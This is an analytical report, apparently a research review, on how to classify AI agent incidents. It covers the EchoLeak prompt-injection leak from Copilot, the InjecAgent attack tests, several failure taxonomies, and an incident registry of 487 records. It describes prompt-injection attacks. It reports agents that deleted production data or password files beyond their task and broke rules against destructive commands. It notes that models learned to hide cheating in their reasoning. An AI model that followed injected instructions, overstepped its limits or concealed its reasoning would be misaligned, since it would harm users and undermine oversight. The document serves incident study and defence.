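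The system factors are the best documented. Reddy and Gujral identify several failed defences, including a filter for malicious instructions, a filter for outgoing links and a restriction on which outside sites the application could contact. But the public record doesn't fully explain the fix. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a patch ready by April but delayed it after engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Change records could show whether the final patch stopped outsiders' text from steering Copilot or only closed the known routes for getting data out.

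The cognitive error is the least certain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, a failure of understanding, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway, a failure of decision-making. Clearer labels on outside content might prevent the first failure, but they wouldn't help much if the model had already identified where the text came from.

EchoLeak also has no obvious starting point. The programmer Willison (2025) describes it as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak, so someone who has to classify the incident under a single cause is in effect choosing the remedy they prefer.

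The official vulnerability records each use a single label. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, calls the weakness "command injection" and scores its severity at 9.3. A more recent copy of the record, Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, uses the code for a broader class of injection and gives a severity score of 7.5. Neither label shows whether the filters, Copilot's access or the model most needed to change.

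### The evidence each factor needs

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the factors investigators can test for with it. Investigators can test for system factors using system prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs. For contextual factors, they can use the user's request, outside content and information about tools. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and details such as timestamps can help with all three groups of factors, as can the settings and access needed to run the system again.

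This matching is a little too simple. Ezell and colleagues list the user's request and outside content as evidence only for contextual factors, but showing that an agent overlooked something also requires knowing what information it had. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 220 failed runs of agent systems to test how much this information matters. An AI investigator found the decisive step 30 percent of the time with the complete record, 19 percent without the agents' inputs, and 17 percent without the inputs or the background information about the task and system. It found the responsible component more often, 66 percent of the time with the complete record and 54 percent without the inputs and background.

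Public databases usually have even less to go on, so they should generally leave the type of cognitive error as "unknown".

Much of the missing evidence is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what every report should include from what companies should keep in case investigators ask:

| | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and scaffolding, with times and identifiers |
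| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation records, changes in each version, and secure access for re-running the incident |
| Tools | Name, version, functions, access requirements and the user data they collect | What the agent tried to do, what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

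The system's exact version seems the most valuable item for the effort it takes, since analysts can use it to group incidents from the same system and investigators can use it to identify what to re-run. The tool information takes more work, although much of it is public and a link would be enough.

Keeping complete logs is harder because they contain private data and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a default period, which companies can extend when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Thirty days can be too short because a mistake can go unnoticed for months, as the first visa application by Anthropic's model did.

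### Where the framework is weak

The system and contextual groups overlap. A system prompt is a system factor, but a conflict between the system prompt and the user's request is a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour in training, which is part of the system but also defines the task. They advise analysts to use whichever group helps them find a remedy, or both.

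That advice suits an investigation but makes statistics unreliable, because two analysts with different remedies in mind would code the same incident differently. A database could avoid this by recording the specific factor, such as "conflicting instructions", and assigning it to a group by a fixed rule, as Verizon does for its incident patterns.

The framework also doesn't clearly cover the people around the agent. None of its listed factors covers absent supervision, as when Shlegeris walked away from the computer, or a person approving an action without reading it. HFACS, by contrast, has whole levels for supervision and organisation. Ezell and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, so an incident schema can easily add such factors. It should do so because the organisation using an agent can often act sooner than the model's developer.

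Reasoning traces are useful but can mislead. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions. They also cite an OpenAI experiment which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the behaviour. A trace that mentions a plan to cheat is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but an innocent-looking trace is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

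Investigators can check some of a trace against other records. If an agent wrote that it had tested a backup, the tool log should show the test. *MASIF* (2026) recommends linking such statements to the matching evidence. In its audit, four AI judges agreed most about events with explicit evidence in the record, such as a badly formed command to a tool.

### Whether coders agree on causes

Ezell and colleagues didn't test whether independent investigators would choose the same factors, but later studies measured agreement on related schemes. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders reached acceptable agreement on types of harm but only moderate agreement on types of failure, so the paper describes its findings about failures as provisional. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports higher agreement, with kappas of 0.74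 to 0.93 for 139 agent incidents. But its categories describe breakdowns between people and agents, such as nobody intervening in time, which are easier to see from outside than a flaw in training.

The best-known scheme for agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems of several AI agents working together. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. Cemri et al. (2025) report a kappa of 0.88 among three annotators on 15 runs, and 0.79 on systems they hadn't used to develop the categories. An AI annotator scored 0.77.

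The 0.88 overstates agreement, because it came after three rounds of refining the definitions. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Three trained annotators independently coded 536 failed runs with complete records, using four broad categories reduced from MAST. Kappa was 0.62 for the choice of main category. When the annotators judged whether each category applied, kappa was 0.69 to 0.72 for three categories but only 0.37 for the fourth, which covers agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress. A fourth annotator then reviewed every case and, in 100 of the 536, settled on an answer that none of the first three had given in full.

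MAST is also narrower than Ezell and colleagues' framework, which looks for causes in training and in the agent's access to tools, while MAST mostly describes what went wrong during a run. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with failures that developers had discussed on GitHub and found that 63 percent were of types with no MAST counterpart. Checking 50 of these failures individually gave 78 percent, but the two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A developer with full logs of a multi-agent system could still use MAST, but it would be a poor choice for a general incident database.

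Whether annotators agree on where a failure began depends heavily on their instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure, and deliberately gave them no shared view of what the agents should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Luan and colleagues instead told their three annotators to choose one step, the earliest fixable error that led to the failure, and all three chose the same step in 74 percent of cases. The 16.2 and 74 percent figures measure different things, but Luan and colleagues' clear rule probably explains much of the gap.

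However, two clear rules can place the start of the same failure at different steps. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Luan and colleagues' rule places the start of the failure at the invention, while Chen and colleagues' rule places it at the check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Each team could code such cases consistently, yet one team's statistics would point to unreliable research and the other's to unreliable checking.

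### One label or several

A schema should therefore record failure locus as a set of contributing factors. A single label forces coders to discard information. The annotators in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) often found mistakes by several agents in one failure, but had to keep only the most serious. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) found in *The CASE Framework* that 82 percent of documented failures of agents in commercial use involved more than one layer of their framework, which runs from the individual agent to the whole fleet. The exact figure deserves some caution because they were arguing that failures cross layers, but EchoLeak and the wrecked desktop computer fit the pattern.

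Allowing several factors doesn't seem to reduce reliability much. In Luan and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.57 for the exact combination of categories, compared with 0.62 for the main category.

A workable field would have separate entries for the model, the scaffolding, the tools and permissions, the inputs, and the people or organisation using the agent. For each, the coder would choose "contributed", "did not contribute" or "unknown", and add the evidence and a confidence rating. Luan and colleagues' definitions would work well for the rating. Confidence is high if the evidence directly supports the answer and no other explanation is as well supported, medium if another explanation is plausible, and low if the evidence is insufficient.

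For EchoLeak, a coder would mark the scaffolding, the permissions and the inputs as "contributed", with high confidence. The model's behaviour also contributed, but the type of cognitive error is unknown. The coder would mark the people using Copilot as "did not contribute", since the attack needed no mistake by an employee. If Microsoft released its logs, the coder could fill in the type of error without changing the other answers.

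For each factor, published figures would show the share of incidents in which it contributed and the share in which its role was unknown. Because an incident can have several factors, the shares would add up to more than 100 percent, as they do for aviation's occurrence categories. An agency that needs a single cause could add a "main factor" field, provided it publishes the rule for choosing that factor and still records the full set.

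## The Agent Incident Registry: 487 records coded for agents

Investigators usually need logs to find where a failure began, but most records of agent incidents are based on public sources. The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues built, gives a good idea of what coders can learn from those sources. Its 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has fields for the agent's role, its autonomy, what triggered the event and whether a safeguard worked. If the sources don't answer a question, the coder enters an explicit missing value.

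### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate records. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, companies, dates and titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 candidates into other records, which left 487. They kept a list of which candidates went into which record, so anyone who disagrees with a merge can undo it and recount.

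Every record needs a source that somebody retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. At the time of the study, 457 records had high confidence and 30 had medium confidence. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so they were quarantined and left out of all counts. This seems better than deleting them, since a source may turn up later. A quotation shows only that a claim appears in the source, and the claim could still be wrong.

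Each record also has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0061. If the curator merges two records, the old identifier points to the surviving record and is never reused. Enkrypt AI's *About AIR*, on the registry's website, compares this system to CVE, which gives software vulnerabilities permanent numbers. The live registry keeps changing, but the study uses a copy frozen on 5 September 2026, so others can check its figures against the same records.

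The total depends heavily on the rules for inclusion. The registry covers generative AI and physical systems such as self-driving cars, but leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output and most cases in which someone tricks a chatbot into saying something. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed only 30 incidents since 2022 (Mawson, 2026, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*), while *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries. None of these totals is the number of agent incidents worldwide. In September 2026 AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes involving agents, most with no known real-world harm, according to an Axios report cited in Marcus (2026), *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. Few of those can have reached any public database.

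### Who acted, and how the event became public

The registry has separate fields for who acted, how the event became public, and whether a real party suffered harm. The first field records whether an agent acted, somebody attacked an AI system, or a person acted on an AI system's output.

| Role | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
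| A person acted on the output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only obtained a response | 2 | 0 |

People often follow bad advice without consequences, and hardly anyone writes about those cases, so the 86 percent doesn't mean that following an AI system's advice is more dangerous than letting an agent act.

The role can be hard to judge, and the curator marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of agent-acted records with realized harm twice, reassigning every debatable record first in whichever direction lowered the share and then in whichever direction raised it. The share ranges from 27 to 42 percent, so readers can see how much it depends on the debatable records. Other databases could do the same for any field that coders find difficult.

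How an event became public turns out to matter much more for the results.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: something went wrong without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

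Of the 202 records of events in the wild and safety failures, 179 (89 percent) involved realized harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations (2 percent). The overall share, 184 of 487 (38 percent), therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the registry contains. If researchers disclosed another 200 weaknesses that had caused no harm and nothing else changed, the overall share would fall to 27 percent, even though agents would be no safer.

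In 459 of the 487 records, how an event became public correctly predicts whether it caused harm. The other 28 justify keeping a separate harm field. In 23, a real-world attack or failure caused no harm. The other five began as research or disclosure but did cause harm. In one, a demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented. In another, someone used an exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of a software package.

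This design is less convincing in one respect, because "safety failure" describes whether there was an attacker, while the other three categories describe how people found out about the incident. If a researcher discovers in a test that an agent deletes files without any attack, both "research demonstration" and "safety failure" apply, but the field allows only one. A separate field for whether there was an attacker would remove the need to choose.

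For most of their analysis, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which a generative system acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24 percent) involved realized harm. If the records were independent, the 95 percent interval would be 20 to 29 percent. But many come from the same websites, and resampling whole websites instead of single records widens the interval to 15–38 percent.

One security research site, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without them, the share of records with realized harm rises from 24 to 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it reaches 40 percent. The 24 percent figure therefore partly reflects how much one site has published. Enkrypt AI suggests that researchers could use the registry to measure trends, but according to the study, changes from year to year reflect the mix of disclosures.

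### Does harm rise with autonomy?

Coders choose the highest level of independent action that the event shows. The system in EchoLeak was an assistant, because it retrieved the malicious email while answering a user's question. The Replit agent was semi-autonomous, because it ran several consequential commands without approval but within a task a user had given it. The Remoteli bot of 2022 was fully autonomous, because it kept choosing and publishing posts without anyone checking them first.

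At first sight, more autonomy means much more harm. Among the 336 records of generative agents acting, the share with realized harm is 8 percent for assistants and 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, while most of the fully autonomous ones are field events. The counts that Kumar and colleagues publish make it possible to separate the two groups:

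| | Assistant | Approval-gated copilot | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized harm, all records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Realized harm, field events | 6 of 7 (86%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 40 of 52 (77%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| Realized harm, disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 (1%) | 0 of 23 (0%) | 0 of 117 (0%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
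| Field events as a share of all records | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

The first and last rows are nearly the same. Within each group of records, most of the apparent effect of autonomy disappears. Fully autonomous systems still have a higher share than semi-autonomous ones, but this depends on the kind of field event. Their share was higher for attacks in the wild (17 of 17 against 24 of 35) and lower for safety failures (13 of 16 against 16 of 17).

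A standard way to remove a difference in composition is direct standardisation, which asks what each autonomy level's share would be if every level had the same mix of records. Of the 336 records, 94 (28 percent) are field events and 242 (72 percent) are disclosures or demonstrations. For fully autonomous systems:

standardised share = (0.28 × 30/33) + (0.72 × 2/26) = 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31

The same calculation gives 25 percent for assistants, 28 percent for approval-gated copilots and 22 percent for semi-autonomous systems. The range shrinks from 8–54 percent to 22–31 percent, and the percentages no longer rise steadily.

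Kumar and colleagues standardise differently, using the full catalogue of 487 records and all four ways of becoming public. Their figures, in the same order as the table, are 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent. These are higher mainly because the full catalogue contains more field events (41 percent of records, against 28 percent of the 336), so they shouldn't be treated as a before-and-after comparison with the 8 and 54 percent. But they also show no steady rise, and semi-autonomous systems again have the lowest figure.

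None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. Field events often become public because they did harm. If autonomous agents cause more damage, they will produce more field events, so an analyst who holds the mix constant removes part of the effect. The registry also has only two field events for approval-gated copilots. To find out whether autonomy increases harm, an analyst would need to know how many tasks agents complete at each level of autonomy, preferably with similar tasks and permissions. A registry of public events can't supply that, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it can.

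### Failures without an attacker

In some of the 92 safety failures, agents ran destructive commands or published things without being asked to. Most of the well-known security tests for agents would not have caught these failures, because those tests start with an attack.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), for example, pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 tests. In one test, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The agent fails if it makes the booking. Of the 62 instructions, 30 would harm the user directly, such as by sending money or unlocking a door, and 32 would steal private data.

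InjecAgent counts a failure only when the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. If an agent ignored the malicious review but then canceled all the user's other appointments on its own initiative, InjecAgent would count that as resisting the attack. That is reasonable for a test of resistance to attackers, but a good score is very weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone with a database.

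Kumar and colleagues also compared the registry's settings with InjecAgent's. The registry has 12 kinds of "attack surface", such as browser agents, plug-ins and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent's cases resemble three of them: 434 match an office assistant, 434 a browser agent and 186 a coding agent. Even this overstates the resemblance, because the tests all run in one generic framework and the three settings are only the nearest equivalents.

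The figure of 92 somewhat overstates the gap for software agents. An agent acted in 82 of the safety failures, but 44 of those agents were physical systems, such as self-driving vehicles, that weren't generative AI and that a test of a language model's tools wouldn't be expected to cover. That leaves 38 failures by generative agents, 34 of which did real harm. Still, those 34 make up 42 percent of the 81 records of realized harm by generative agents, so a developer who tests only against attackers is ignoring a large share of the recorded harm. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases of damage without an attacker, though its rules for inclusion may differ.

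A test without an attacker has to give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it does more than the user asked. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 such scenarios for *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the password file. An ordinary test of ability could still have given those agents full marks, because they removed the rubbish.

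Across about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went too far in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of cases, depending on the model. The other three products, which ask less often, did so in 5.4 to 27.7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent, depending on the product. An incident record that named only the model would miss most of this difference.

In the paired tests, Claude Code never went too far when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did so 17.1 percent of the time without that passage. Tests that list the limits may therefore hide the problem, since real users rarely list them.

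Qu and colleagues can calculate rates because they know how many times each agent ran. But their rates don't apply to everyday use, because they chose scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one. The registry shows which failures have happened outside a laboratory, and tests like these can show which products are more prone to them.

### Fields that public sources couldn't fill

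Coders could usually establish who acted, how the event became public and whether anyone was harmed. They did much worse at establishing what the agent had access to and whether there was any attempt to stop it.

| Field | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard worked | The sources say nothing in 390 of 487 records (80%) |
| The agent's access to tools | "Unknown" in all 487 |
| What set off the event | "Other" in 113 (23%) |
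| Delegated authority, reversibility and financial loss | Too few answers to analyse |

The lack of data on safeguards is particularly disappointing. Somebody designing a safeguard would like to know how often similar ones have worked, but only 97 records have this information. Even those are a poor sample, because people seldom report an attack that a safeguard quietly stopped. Enkrypt AI describes the presence and outcome of safeguards as "coded on every record", but that includes records coded as "unknown".

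A field that is unknown in every record is odd, because public accounts do sometimes describe an agent's access, as they did with the broad token in the PocketOS deletion. Perhaps the definition required more detail than any source gave, or nobody had time to fill the field in. Either way, it takes up space on the form. A database that relies on public sources could replace it with an easier question, such as whether the source mentions excessive permissions.

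For the 113 records under "other", coders had something to enter, but none of the seven named categories fitted. The seven are indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions in something the agent reads), direct prompt injection, a malicious component, an ordinary software vulnerability, misuse, the physical environment, and action by the agent without an adversary. Nearly a quarter of records fall outside this list, so it probably needs at least one more category. Kumar and colleagues kept the original wording from which they derived the categories, so they can add one and reclassify the old records without going back to the sources, much as Verizon did with its incident patterns.

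Because of the missing answers on reversibility and financial loss, the registry records little about blast radius beyond whether harm occurred. An agent that deletes one customer's files and one that takes down a hospital would both get a "yes". The way the registry counts incidents can also hide their scale. Mawson reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The registry would probably give them a single record, the same as for one agent that uploaded one image.

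### The OWASP categories as a crosswalk

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten categories, from ASI01, "agent goal hijack", to ASI10, "rogue agents". It gives EchoLeak as an example of the first and the Replit deletion as an example of the last.

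Kumar and colleagues map their records to these categories using written rules, each of which states the minimum evidence required. A record can have several codes, with the dominant one listed first. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes, about 2.1 each. The other 36, mostly failures of perception or planning in physical systems, are marked "out of scope" to distinguish them from records that a coder missed.

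Some of the categories are hard to tell apart using public evidence. Under the registry's rules, ASI02 ("tool misuse") applies when an agent uses a tool unsafely but stays within its privileges, and ASI10 applies when it acts outside its intended function or authorised scope. If an agent had technical permission to delete a database but not its user's consent, people could reasonably choose either code or both. Knowing what access the agent had would help, but the registry's field for this has no answers.

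ASI10 also includes agents that an attacker operates. A count of "rogue agents" would therefore mix agents that went wrong by themselves with agents that followed an attacker's instructions, and these need different defences. The OWASP codes are useful for finding similar cases, but they can't replace a field for adversary presence.

The crosswalk also needs a version number, because OWASP revises its lists. In August 2026, OWASP released a new edition of its related list for applications that use large language models. It kept all ten categories but reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The codes follow the ranking, so the reordering changed their meanings. LLM07 meant "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and means "misinformation" in 2026, according to the security company Invicti. The old LLM07 is now LLM08, with a new name and a wider scope.

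A record labelled only "LLM07" is therefore as ambiguous as the FAA's category D, and a chart of LLM07 over time would combine two unrelated problems. Writing "LLM07:2025" avoids this. The agent list hasn't been renumbered yet, but it may be. OWASP (2026) has already linked the new edition of the LLM list to it, so somebody will have to check those links whenever either list changes.

If OWASP publishes a new list, Kumar and colleagues can write new rules and run them on the same records, because they keep the crosswalk separate from the facts of each incident and give it a version. They also record where each label came from. Of the 451 records, 271 still have at least one label that the curator chose earlier, 175 have labels from the rules alone, and 5 have a deliberate exception.

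The number of records in a category doesn't measure its danger. In August 2026, OWASP's contributors again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk, even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti reports that misinformation, by contrast, ranked far higher in the incident record than in the contributors' vote. It's unclear from the counts alone whether the experts are overestimating prompt injection or victims seldom notice it.

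### Who coded the records, and who owns them

Nobody has yet measured how consistently different people would code the registry's records. The second reviewer saw the curator's labels, and the curator may have started from a rule engine's labels, since Enkrypt AI says the engine classifies records before the curator reviews them. The lack of a measurement matters most for autonomy and the debatable roles, where a small change in interpretation could change the labels of many records. Two people could independently code a random sample of 100 records from the original sources to give a first estimate of agreement for each field.

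The search was in English, and the registry doesn't record the country or the language of the source. An agent failure that only Japanese or Brazilian newspapers covered could easily be missing, and nobody can estimate how many such cases there are.

Kumar and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. They work for the software company Anaconda, which sells security products for agents. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, whose products find and reduce risks in companies' AI systems. Anaconda stands to benefit if customers think agents are dangerous and existing tests are inadequate, and the InjecAgent comparison supports the second of these beliefs. However, the team kept 280 disclosures and demonstrations out of its count of realized harm, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to frighten customers. The incentive is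 more likely to have affected which events the team looked for and how it decided borderline cases.

Outsiders could check this by recoding the records, but the website's terms reserve all rights, and people are asked to contact Enkrypt AI before reusing the data. The company promises an open licence when the study is formally published. When the authors froze the data, a planned corrections process independent of their employer was not yet running.

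## Coding autonomy in 695 reported incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports very high agreement between independent coders about autonomy, but the coders had only two levels to choose from. The Agent Incident Registry's team did not test whether independent coders agree about autonomy.

### How 3,754 records became 695

Wang and colleagues started with all records in AIAAIC (2,249) and the AI Incident Database (1,505) on 17 June 2026. Many titles don't mention an agent, so they searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. These searches found 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates, checked the other 950 against their sources and excluded 255, leaving 695. Of the excluded records, 135 didn't involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 concerned something other than a breakdown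 between an agent and people, such as a dispute over training data.

They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search hadn't found, and 23 met the criteria.

estimated missed incidents = 2,775 × 23 / 280 = 228

The 695 incidents are therefore probably about three-quarters of the qualifying incidents. Some events may also appear twice. Among records with "agent" in the title, six of 30 distinct events were in both repositories. The same overlap across all 979 records would mean about 163 duplicates rather than 29. The overlap may be smaller for other kinds of incident, but this is worth checking.

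The set includes many systems that few people would call agents today, such as an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when asked for a more professional headshot. Wang and colleagues deliberately included such cases as a baseline to see how failures change when a system does more by itself.

### Twelve failure modes and two bands

Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions into categories. The full team then merged some categories and split others, and the two researchers recoded the 200 incidents after each revision. This took more than 16 rounds and produced 12 failure modes.

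The schema splits a mode when its incidents differ in what the user could have done. For example, "no timely intervention" means nobody had a chance to stop the agent, while "intervention or handoff failure" means someone tried and couldn't. This is a good reason to split a category because the first problem calls for a pause before risky actions, and the second calls for a working stop button.

Coders then placed each incident in one of two autonomy bands, based on the role people actually had when the failure occurred. In the low band, the user directs or shares the work and is involved in each contribution the agent makes. In the high band, the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or watches. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is in the high band, even though Autopilot is Level 2 on SAE's driving automation scale, because the driver's hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds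 in 37 minutes.

Wang and colleagues used only two bands because incident reports rarely give consistent details of approval requirements or background activity. Two coders independently labelled 139 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.95 on autonomy. If those incidents had the same mix as the full set (65 percent low and 35 percent high), the coders must have agreed on nearly all of them:

chance agreement = 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545

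observed agreement = 0.545 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.545) = 0.977

That means the coders disagreed on about three of the 139 incidents. They had refined the definitions together over many rounds, so newcomers would probably agree less often. Still, this is good evidence that coders can learn something about autonomy from public sources.

The disadvantage is that the high band includes both a user who approves the agent's plan beforehand and one who reads a summary afterwards, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only the first user had a chance to prevent the harm, and someone designing a safeguard would want to know whether the user had that chance.

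### What differs between the bands

An incident can have several failure modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | Share high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 28% |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 18% |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 50% |
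| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 44% |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 35% |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | 25% |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to regain control and can't | 25 | 17 | 40% |
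| No effective repair | Nobody can undo the result or put it right | 22 | 20 | 48% |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour shifts over repeated use | 43 | 13 | 23% |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 | 64% |
| Emotional and cognitive dependency | People come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 | 9% |

All 12 failure modes occur in both bands, so a database could use one list for chatbots and for agents that work alone. But the modes are so broad that "No effective repair" covers both Microsoft's Copilot repeating false accusations against a German journalist three days after their removal and Google's Antigravity agent deleting a user's entire drive partition. The first case needed a lasting correction and the second needed a backup, so the failure mode is much more useful when the database also records autonomy.

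The two most lopsided results are fairly unsurprising. "No timely intervention" incidents are mostly high autonomy, partly because of how the bands are defined, since a person involved in every step will usually have a chance to object. Dependency incidents are mostly low autonomy because they often involve companion chatbots, which can cause dependency just by holding a conversation.

The 12 modes may not be enough for highly autonomous agents. Wang and colleagues point out that they derived the modes from a set in which low-autonomy incidents predominate. All 23 of the missed incidents fitted the existing modes, but the sample is so small that as many as one in eight missed incidents could still need a new mode. A stronger test would have people who had never seen the list develop categories from the 242 high-autonomy incidents alone.

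The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Some of the differences between bands may therefore come from newer products or from what journalists now choose to cover, rather than from autonomy. Comparing low- and high-autonomy incidents from the same year would help, if there are enough of them.

The data collected by Wang and colleagues cannot show whether lower autonomy prevents failures, because they include only failures. If an approval step prevented 99 of 100 deletions, only the remaining one could appear. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails, not whether it fails, because every failure mode occurred in both autonomy bands. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, the coding product that asks before continuing overstepped less often than the others, which suggests that lower autonomy can also prevent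 failures.

### PocketOS and Kiro

Wang and colleagues use the nine-second PocketOS deletion as an example of "no timely intervention" at high autonomy. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, quoted in Tom's Hardware, it ran into an obstacle and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume.

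According to a report in the AI Incident Database, an AI agent's instructions prohibited it from running destructive commands without the user's approval, but it did so anyway. A form that recorded only whether approval was required would contain the answer "yes" and no record that the agent broke the rule.

The second case is harder to code because the parties disagree about the cause. In December 2025, an outage in one region of mainland China took down a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the 13-hour outage by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and says the same thing could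 have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry includes both accounts. Wang and colleagues treat the agent's role as established and add that it inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a two-person sign-off. They also describe the outage as at least the second such disruption within months, but Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false".

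The dispute is mainly about the cause. A misconfigured role would explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not who decided to delete it, and Amazon's statement doesn't address whether a person approved the deletion. A coder could reasonably enter high autonomy with medium confidence. The coder could also record permissions as a contributing factor, since both accounts support that.

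### Finer scales

Numbered scales of automation go back to a ten-level one for operating undersea equipment remotely, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). For sorting companies' agents by risk, the framework uses a newer scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
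|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

The first two roles correspond roughly to the low band and the other three to the high band. The finer scale separates approvers from observers. However, Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, so a level 4 (approver) label doesn't guarantee that a person approved anything. An incident record would need to state whether the approver was human.

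The scale also describes how developers design an agent to work, and one product can cover several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 products and rated Claude Code at levels 1 to 4, depending on its settings. Copying a product's level into an incident record would therefore often not show which level applied during the incident. The index also has separate fields for which actions need approval and how a user can stop the agent, and these could be useful background.

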